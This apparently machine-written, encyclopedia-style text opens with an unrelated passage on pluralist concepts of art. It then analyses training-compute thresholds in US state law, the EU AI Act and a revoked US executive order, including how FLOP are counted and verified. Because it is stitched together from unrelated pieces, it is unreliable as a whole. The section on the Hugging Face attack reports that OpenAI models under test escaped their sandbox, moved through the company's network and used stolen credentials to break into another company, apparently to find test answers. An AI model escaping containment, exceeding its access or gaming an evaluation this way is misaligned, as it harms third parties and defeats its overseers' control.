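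*Art Concept Pluralism* (Mag Uidhir and Magnus 2011) concludes instead that there are several legitimate concepts of art. It compares art to species, for which biologists also use more than one concept. One groups organisms that interbreed, which is useful for many purposes but doesn't work for organisms that reproduce asexually. Another groups organisms by their observable characteristics and ignores their ancestry. A third follows ancestry but doesn't give a stable classification. Biologists use whichever concept suits the inquiry, and for most organisms the choice makes little difference. The four art concepts that Mag Uidhir and Magnus suggest correspond roughly to the competing definitions that philosophers have defended.

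| Concept of art | What it covers | Inquiries it suits | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Historical | Artifacts that belong to an art-historical tradition | History | Outsider art, Martian art |
| Conventional | Artifacts that artworld institutions recognise | Sociology, anthropology, law, economics | Outsider art, Martian art |
| Aesthetic | Artifacts with an aesthetic function | Questions of value and perception | Much conceptual art |
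| Communicative | Artifacts that convey some content | Learning, emotion, moral evaluation | Purely formal music |

On this view, a counterexample shows that a concept of art is unsuitable for some purpose, which is less than its author hoped to show. If the conventional concept leaves out whittling from Appalachia, that is a reason not to use it when the aim is to appreciate whittling, but not a reason to abandon it. Not every concept is acceptable, though. Biologists would reject a concept of species that sorted animals by how they taste, because no biological inquiry needs it, and Mag Uidhir and Magnus want to hold concepts of art to the same standard.

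The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that several concepts of art need not be separate. We call both Socrates and his diet healthy, in different senses, but the diet is healthy because of what it does for Socrates. One concept of art might be central in the same way, with the others depending on it. Mag Uidhir and Magnus agree that something connects the four concepts, and they look for it in the aims of inquiry into art, such as historical understanding and the appreciation of works. They then need a way to tell which inquiries are about art. They suggest going by the questions people ask, and leave the details for another occasion.

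## Training-compute thresholds in law and how the compute is counted

Most legal definitions of a frontier model list a few conditions, each necessary and together sufficient, and one of them is an amount of computation. In the European Union's definition, reaching that amount only creates a presumption that a model qualifies. The number in a law is not enough to determine which models the law covers, because the computation behind a model can be counted in several ways.

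### The numbers in the legal texts

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to define which models companies would have to report to the government. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting rules would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and to any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 (Federal Register, 2023). For models not trained mainly on such data, exceeding 10^26 operations was therefore both necessary and sufficient. This interim test did not require a foundation model, so read literally it would have covered a chess program trained with that much compute.

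The order had a separate interim test for foreigners who trained models on American cloud services. It combined the 10^26 figure with a minimum size for the computing cluster, so a large training run alone did not meet the test. Another order revoked all of this in January 2025, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The current New York text, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, and the Illinois General Assembly's text of Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) use the same wording. New York's RAISE Act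 originally also had a cost floor and a clause on distilled models (models trained on the outputs of stronger ones), but the amendments of March 2026 removed both, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would put the same threshold into federal law.

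The European Union's threshold is lower and only creates a presumption. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A developer can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, so exceeding the threshold is neither sufficient nor necessary for classification.

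A second European threshold helps determine whether a model is general-purpose at all. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an "indicative criterion" that training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission treats meeting the criterion only as evidence and allows exceptions in both directions. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech meets the criterion and still isn't general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model below 10^23 FLOP is. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

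| Text | Training compute | Other condition | Role of the number | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110, interim reporting test | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | None | Necessary and sufficient for each kind of model | Revoked January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Foundation model | Necessary, and sufficient for any foundation model | In force since 1 January 2026 |
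| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 | Foundation model | As in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Foundation model | As in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | More than 10^26 | As in California | As in California | Discussion draft |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 | General-purpose model | Sufficient for a rebuttable presumption, not necessary | In force |
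| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 | Generates language, or images or video from text | Evidence only | Non-binding |

### Where 10^26 came from

The figure of 10^26 entered American policy with the 2023 order. No model on the market had crossed it at the time, and the Center for Data Innovation names Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first that did. So apart from the clause on biological data, the interim test initially covered no existing models, and a critic in 2023 could only have objected that it left out a model already dangerous enough to include.

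The order's drafters seem to have wanted a threshold that existing models fell just below and the next generation would cross. The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for the exact number. The order used it provisionally for a reporting rule, and the Commerce Department was to replace it with a better-informed threshold and keep that up to date. Instead, states adopted the number as a condition in three statutes. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that the Illinois threshold mirrors the one in the order, which by then was no longer in force.

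The Commission arrived at its 10^23 FLOP figure differently. It started from a remark in the AI Act that models with at least a billion parameters should count as general, then looked up how much compute developers had used to train models of roughly that size. The eight models it listed range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An earlier list had included several smaller training runs by academic groups and non-profits. The Commission decided that these research models were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover, dropped them, and changed its proposed threshold. It thus chose the examples first and fitted the number to them, as a test by counterexamples requires.

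### Why regulators chose compute

The AI Act describes a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission considered it infeasible to list the tasks and abilities that would meet this description. Many developers have to decide whether their models meet it, and a numerical threshold is much easier for them to use.

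Training compute reflects both how many parameters a model has (the values adjusted during training) and how much text it is trained on. Regulators could have set a threshold based on parameters alone, but it would not account for the amount of text. One model on the Commission's list has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, compute correlates more closely with performance than either parameters or data alone, and is difficult to manipulate.

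That correlation is strongest among models built in similar ways, and the Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

Developers also know a model's training compute early, because they have to reserve chips for a large run well in advance. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total before the main run starts. A provider that sees it will cross 10^25 FLOP has two weeks to notify the Commission, even if training has barely begun. California's duties likewise apply to "frontier developers", including anyone who has started training a model and intends to use enough compute to meet the threshold.

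Ansari gives three reasons why compute is convenient to regulate: large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them; governments can restrict access to the chips; and people can count the operations. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and hide.

### Estimating the total

For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the Commission gives this approximation:

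C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, which are the words and word fragments the model processes. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Two come from processing the token, when the model multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a running sum. About four more come from working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. The formula leaves out some operations that grow with the length of the passage the model handles at once, but these are usually a small part of the total for large models.

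Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 3.6 times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. The EU presumes that this model poses systemic risk, while in California, New York and Illinois it is an ordinary foundation model. At 400 billion parameters, it would cross the European threshold after about 4.2 trillion training tokens and the American threshold after about 42 trillion. Meta's Llama 3 405B is very close to this model, with training compute that the Austrian regulator RTR puts at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *Neu*.

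A developer can also calculate compute from the hardware. The Commission's formula for this is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the duration of training in seconds, H the peak speed of a chip, and U the average share of that speed achieved. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. At the 50% utilisation the Commission assumes in its own examples, the chips together perform about 9.9 × 10^18 operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^25 in six weeks. The developer can check this result against the one from the other formula.

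Neither method is exact. The Commission accepts any estimate that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%, so a provider could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25. Although the statute sets an exact threshold, a model whose true total is between about 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 may be placed on the wrong side of it. Such errors hardly matter if developers' training runs differ by factors of ten, but they matter a good deal if many developers plan runs just under the limit.

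### What goes into the count

The formulas give the number of operations in one training run, but developing a model usually involves several rounds of training, data that other models produced, and failed experiments. The choice of which of these to count partly determines which models the law covers.

California and Illinois use the same single sentence to define which compute counts. The total must include the first training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that the developer later makes to an existing foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data, and reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. The European rule, set out in the AI Act's preamble and the Commission's guidelines, is broader and far more detailed. Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

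| Computation spent on | European Commission's guidelines, for the 10^25 line | California and Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original training run | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Does not count | Not mentioned |
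| Training models whose weights go into a merged model | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training the stronger model used in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training separate models that score the main model's attempts | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Testing the finished model | Does not count | Not mentioned |

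Operations marked "not mentioned" may still count toward the total in California and Illinois. Both statutes list what the total "shall include", which leaves room for other operations, and a regulator or court may have to decide whether they count.

California's statute counts computing for reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. If a developer spends 8.5 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.05 × 10^26, and the model passes the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model only because both are counted. Without the counting clause, a developer could have argued that "trained" referred to the original run alone. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts and then learns from their scores, and producing the attempts can take much of the computation. The words "computing for" reinforcement learning seem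 to include that work, but the statute does not say so explicitly.

California's clause has no time limit, so a developer that keeps training a released model can later push it over the compute threshold. The European Commission similarly treats everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, and tells providers to keep tracking its total compute for as long as the model is in use. This does not fully match the AI Act's preamble, which describes the total as covering activities that improve a model "prior to deployment".

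Many developers now train on synthetic data, such as text that other models have written. The European Commission counts the operations used to generate this data toward training compute, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the operations for all 100.

This rule alone can determine whether a model crosses the European threshold. By the 6 × P × D formula, training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. If one trillion of those tokens were the best tenth of ten trillion generated by a 400-billion-parameter model, the compute for generating all ten trillion would also count. Generating a token takes only the two forward operations per parameter, so this would add 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would be 1.64 × 10^25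 FLOP, and the law would presume systemic risk. If all ten trillion tokens were public, the compute for generating them would not count, and the total would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The two models could have identical parameters and differ only in their history. Whether a data set is public does not affect what a model trained on it can do. The Commission does have a practical reason for the exception, since developers often cannot distinguish synthetic text on the open internet from other text.

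In Europe, the compute used to generate discarded samples counts, because all of the samples had to be produced before the good ones could be selected. Failed experiments do not count if they contributed only what people learned from them. By the same reasoning, a company that abandons a huge training run and reuses none of the weights can leave it out, even if the run taught its engineers how to train the next model for half the price. This is sensible if the total is meant to indicate the capability of one model, but it would be a poor rule if the total were meant to indicate how advanced the company is.

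A developer can merge two compatible models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no compute. If each model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the Commission counts 1.2 × 10^25 for the merged model, which puts it above the threshold that neither original reached. Often, though, both models are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and the guidelines do not specify whether to count the base model's compute twice. Counting it once seems right because the developer performed those operations only once, and this could keep the merged model below the threshold.

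When a weaker model is trained by distillation from a stronger one, the operations used to train the stronger model don't count toward the weaker model's total, even if they were far above the threshold. The operations the stronger model uses to generate private training data for the weaker one do count, but they are usually much fewer than those used to train the stronger model.

Sparse models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, of which 40 billion are active at a time, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Using the total parameter count in the 6 × P × D formula gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nine times the European threshold. Using only the active parameters gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just over a third of the threshold.

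In its compute formula, the Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers this formula only for dense models and gives none specifically for sparse ones. Its more general method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the number of operations in each pass. Inactive parameters perform no operations, so this method supports the lower figure, which counts only active parameters. California's definition leads to the same answer because it refers to the computing power used.

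The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, although less precise operations are faster and cost less to run. Article 51 mentions only floating-point operations, while the American texts also cover integer operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that none of these thresholds includes the computation a finished model uses to answer questions.

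### When somebody else does the extra training

Many companies modify models that others have built, and the Commission does not want every small change to make a company responsible for a whole model. It suggests treating a company as the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, this means more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

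The cut-off is relative because training a large model on the same amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one. As a result, a company could use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the larger model without becoming its provider under this criterion, even though a new model trained with that much compute would exceed the European threshold. The Commission expects that few modifications reach the one-third cut-off at present, and says the rule is mainly meant for the future.

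California has no such fraction, and its law is harder to apply when one company fine-tunes another's model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company fine-tunes it with another 6 × 10^24. The counting clause appears to add the two, which gives 1.01 × 10^26 and makes the result a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and neither company has done that alone. The wording allows two readings. Under the first, the law covers the model but nobody has any duties. Under the second, the first company's operations count toward the second company's total, so a modest amount of fine-tuning makes the second company a frontier developer.

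A proposed Senate amendment to the Illinois General Assembly's bill would have freed the original developer from responsibility for versions that an unaffiliated person creates, and made that person a frontier developer if they met the definition for the new version. It would not have settled whose computing operations count toward that person's total.

### Who checks the figures

Developers calculate their own training-compute totals. Ansari (April 2026) found that the EU's rules, the 2023 US executive order and Britain's voluntary system all relied on companies' figures and had no independent technical way to verify them.

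In the EU, a provider that notifies the Commission must state its estimate of training compute to two significant figures and explain how it arrived at it. If a provider should have notified and did not, the Commission can classify the model anyway and impose a fine. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A provider that estimates its model's training compute at below 10^25 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission. Unless the model qualifies for the open-source exemption, however, the provider must keep documentation of the training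 process, and the EU's AI Office can ask for it.

California requires less, since a frontier model's transparency report must include its release date, languages, intended uses and several other things, but not its training compute. A company that believes it is under 10^26 doesn't have to publish or file anything under the Act, so the public may never learn that it made a calculation. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Employees who report violations have legal protection, and an insider may be the most likely person to expose a wrong figure.

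New York has given its Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking and enforcement powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the department might use them to request compute figures. Illinois requires independent audits only of large developers of frontier models. These audits can show whether such a developer follows its safety rules, but they will not cover a company that has wrongly concluded it is not a large developer.

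Outsiders have some evidence to work with. Cloud providers record how many chips a customer used and for how long, because they bill for it, but no provider keeps these records for a company that uses its own data centre. Researchers have trained classifiers that recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Ansari cautions that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who try to disguise their work. While it was in force, the 2023 order also required companies to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters, and officials could have compared those reports with what developers declared.

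The most direct check would be a tamper-resistant counter on each chip. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop one, and another four years to get it into enough data centres. The counter would record operations but not their purpose, so an inspector would still need the company's own records to tell a training run from a failed experiment, which the EU leaves out of the total.

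## Capable models that fall below the compute thresholds

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Some took considerably less. According to the Chinese news site IT之家, McCandlish added that people outside Anthropic had generally overestimated its training compute, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms rather than more compute.

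California, New York and Illinois count a model as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations. Their statutes therefore exclude models that advanced the frontier with less compute. A model can be at the frontier without exceeding the threshold, even if the frontier includes only models with unprecedented capabilities.

California's legislature left some models, those from smaller companies or behind the frontier, to a later law, according to the findings in AGORA's text of SB 53. But Anthropic is one of the largest developers, and its models that fell below the compute threshold were not behind the frontier. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the exclusion of foundation models below the threshold among the changes that narrowed an earlier version of the bill to satisfy its opponents.

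### What Anthropic did not disclose

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the original run. Without that clarification, the statement would have meant little for California, which counts such training towards the total.

But Anthropic gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how it counted compute. It is unclear whether it included the operations that other models used to generate private training data. The European Commission counts these operations, while the state laws do not mention them. If training a model took 7 × 10^25 operations and generating its data took another 4 × 10^25, the model would be below 10^26 if only training were counted and above it if data generation were included.

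Outsiders can only guess which models are below the threshold. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the computing behind large models, guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and perhaps Opus 5.0 are below it, and that the larger Mythos and Fable models and probably Opus 5.5 are above it. Nesov had earlier estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations. A close observer can be wrong by enough to place a model on the wrong side of the threshold, and a regulator who relies on outside estimates could make the same mistake.

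The disclosure is also weak evidence about other companies' models. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it cannot see their figures, so their leading models may well be above 10^26. The disclosure is also weaker evidence against the European threshold, because McCandlish expects that a threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic has favoured since June, would cover more Claude models. Some of the models in question are therefore probably between 10^25 and 10^26, where the EU already presumes systemic risk.

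### Why California's law did not reach the Hugging Face attack

McCandlish also blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for a gap that became public in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off and no direct internet access. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models exploited an unknown flaw in the internal service that fetched software for them, and moved through OpenAI's network until they reached a machine that was online. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

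Under SB 53, a developer has to report such an event only if it involves a frontier model and qualifies as a "critical safety incident". The attack seems not to have met the second condition. A loss of control qualifies only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also qualifies, but the law reserves that term for events such as 50 or more deaths, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The National Law Review lists another kind of incident that seems closer to the attack, in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, but KQED notes that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

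According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), state officials said that the attack did not meet the law's "reporting threshold". This phrase appears to refer to the severity of the incident, not to the compute threshold. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. If any of the models involved took more than 10^26 operations to train, the compute threshold did not cause the gap. If none did, the attack was outside the law for two reasons, and lowering the compute threshold would have removed only one of them. McCandlish's explanation is therefore incomplete at best.

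California's Government Operations Agency has recommended changing the part of the law that did exclude the attack. It published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). Developers would have to report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt, and most reports would be due in two days instead of 15, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The recommendations go to the legislature, which returns on 7 December.

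It is less clear which developers the new rules would cover. The press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) promises baseline standards for all AI companies, while UA.News and Wiblin describe duties for large developers of advanced models. If the legislature widens the incident definition but keeps the compute threshold in the present definition of a frontier model, a developer would have to report the harmless escape of a model that took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train, but not the same escape by a model that took 9 × 10^25, even if the second model was better at hacking.

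### Better algorithms

Algorithmic improvements, such as a better model design or better training data, let developers get more capability from the same number of operations, or the same capability from fewer. As a result, a model trained below the threshold can have capabilities that once required a training run above it.

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. A capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^26 / 3^2, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, two years later. If a legislature had set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP because it was worried about that capability, it would then miss models that had the capability but used only a ninth of the threshold compute.

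| Yearly fall in the compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twofold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Ninefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 |

The 10^26 FLOP threshold dates from October 2023. If training methods become three times more efficient each year, a model trained three years later with just under 10^26 FLOP would be as capable as one trained with 27 times as much compute using 2023 methods. The threshold would then be 27 times more permissive, even though no one had amended it.

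The real rate is uncertain, but Nesov guesses that the improvements that became available in 2026 amounted to about a factor of three. The pace may be rising. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR measured capability, not efficiency, but if efficiency gains also came twice as fast, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, because developers would make two years' progress in one.

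*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay that estimates how much AI speeds up its own development, includes a guess that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress, with the rest coming from more training compute and more spending on data. If that is roughly right, compute thresholds measure something that accounts for less than half of the improvement in new models.

Two capable open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) were trained with only about a third of the compute needed to reach even the European threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a sparse model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Applied to active parameters only, the 6 × P × D formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's dense Llama 3 405B, from the same year, took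 more than eleven times as much compute, yet DeepSeek-V3 outscored it on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek published. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Both models fell behind the leaders long ago, but when they were released they were close enough to count as frontier models under a broad definition.

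### Reinforcement learning after the original run

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Reinforcement learning then makes it better at using what it learned, and can teach it to work through long problems in steps.

IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* includes figures for comparing models with nearly identical pretraining, which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published in December 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so similar losses mean that two models were about equally good at this when pretraining ended. The figures also include capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

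| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

OpenAI's models gained 22 points with hardly any change in pretraining loss. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning at large scale. The figures do not include training compute, so we can't tell from them how many extra operations each gain took, but California would count those operations toward its threshold. Reinforcement learning therefore causes under-inclusion only when it adds more capability than the same number of operations would have added in pretraining. If a developer uses 5 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and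 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total rises by a fifth, to 6 × 10^25, and the model stays well under the threshold however much it has improved.

Broader trends fit this explanation. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason before they answer. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining loss despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining. Pretraining has also improved considerably since GPT-5.3, so this pattern may not last.

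### Distillation

A smaller "student" model trained by distillation from a stronger "teacher" does not have to learn everything from raw text, because the teacher's answers contain much of what the teacher learned in its larger training run.

Developers have a commercial reason to use distillation, because a smaller model that keeps most of a large model's ability is far cheaper to serve. In December 2024, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its large model, Claude 3.0 Opus, and $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus but kept it in-house, using it to generate training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's attempts during training. Nesov suspects that the newer Opus 4.8 similarly learned in part from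 the larger Mythos 5, but this is speculation.

Suppose a teacher model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and uses a trillion parameters on each token. Generating a trillion tokens for its student takes 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 operations. If the student's own training takes 2 × 10^25, its total is 2.2 × 10^25 even with data generation included, and it is not a frontier model in any of the three states. The operations that contributed most to the student's capability are counted in the teacher's total.

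In California, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model. If a company uses an unreleased frontier model as the teacher for a student model that is not a frontier model, it can release the student without publishing a report on either. A large developer must still assess the risk of using the teacher in-house, but the public uses only the student.

Some developers may also keep a model's training compute under a threshold on purpose, to avoid the duties that come with crossing it.

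### Extra computation when the model answers

A finished model can do better on a hard task by using more computation, either to reason at greater length before it answers or to try many times and keep the best result. No threshold counts this additional computation.

Suppose a model writes a working program in one attempt out of ten, and an automatic test shows which attempts work. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 22 succeeds is 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90%. A user who can pay for 22 attempts has, in practice, a much more capable model than a user who pays for one. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the improvement is usually smaller.

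Generating reasoning takes very little computation compared with training. A model with 400 billion parameters performs about 8 × 10^17 operations to generate a million tokens of reasoning. Training it took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, as many as generating 45 million answers of that length. Counting a user's computation towards the total would therefore hardly ever push a model over a threshold, and the total would still not reflect how much the reasoning improves the model's capabilities.

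Extra computation also makes it harder to describe which models a rule should cover. If the rule targets models above a certain level of risk, the same model could fall below that level when a user spends one dollar on a task and above it when the user spends ten thousand. Someone has to decide how much spending to assume before anyone can tell whether the definition has missed the model.

### Narrow models trained on biological data

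A model of proteins or DNA can be highly capable in its own field with far less training compute than a general-purpose model, because it does not have to learn languages, programming or history. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale presented in 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP to train. That is a hundredth of the threshold in the state laws, but ten times the threshold that the 2023 executive order set for biological sequence data.

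Lowering the state threshold to 10^24 would still not cover such models, because they are not foundation models. If the aim is to regulate models by their level of risk, a dangerous protein model is a counterexample to the foundation-model requirement as much as to the compute threshold.

### Whether the largest runs still come first

Defenders of compute thresholds can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that better algorithms also help developers with large budgets. Whoever combines the best methods with the most compute should therefore still reach a new capability first. A threshold would then cover each dangerous capability when it first appeared, even if smaller models acquired it later.

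The Mythos models support the reply. In March 2026 a leak revealed that Anthropic had a model larger than Opus, which it believed was a step change in hacking ability (Mowshowitz, *AI #162*). If Nesov is right that Mythos took more than 10^26 FLOP, California's definition included the model that mattered most for cybersecurity at the time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that new abilities emerge as pretraining improves, most recently in cybersecurity and mathematics. This is weaker support because better algorithms can improve pretraining without a larger run.

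Other evidence counts against the reply. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was larger than the company's earlier models and predicted text better than o1 or o3, but it scored 137 in Kaplan's comparison, while o1, released in 2024, scored 142.5. Mowshowitz finds that a case for a sudden jump at Mythos can be made from public models alone, but that it disappears once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, which suggests a general acceleration. McCandlish's statement also contradicts the strict form of the reply, because some of the models that pushed the frontier in 2026 were below the threshold.

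A weaker claim still holds, that the largest runs often reach the most worrying capabilities first and so give some warning. Nesov's guesses suggest that the warning may be short. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the new methods of 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a developer using them could now match it with 10^26 FLOP. After any further improvement, the law would not cover the matching model. California's legislature might accept that, because it wanted to track the frontier and its law would at least have covered the first model. But New York's stated purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk, and the later model poses that risk too, since a criminal can use it just as well even though it was trained with less compute.

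## Models above the compute thresholds that may not need covering

Growing training budgets push ordinary models above a fixed compute threshold, even as better algorithms allow capable models to be trained below it. Ansari puts the growth in frontier training compute at a doubling about every six months, or fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a slightly faster trend of 4.6-fold a year. If the largest training run today only just reaches a threshold, then at that rate the largest run three years from now will use 4.6^3, or about 97, times as much compute. A model trained with the threshold amount will then use about 1% as much compute as the largest run.

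Training at a fixed scale also gets cheaper over time. At half their peak speed, H100 chips need about 56 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations. If a chip-hour costs $2 to rent, that run costs about $112 million. A run at the European threshold costs about $11 million, which many start-ups could raise. If the price of computing halves every two years, the larger run will cost $28 million after four years.

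### How many models will cross 10^26

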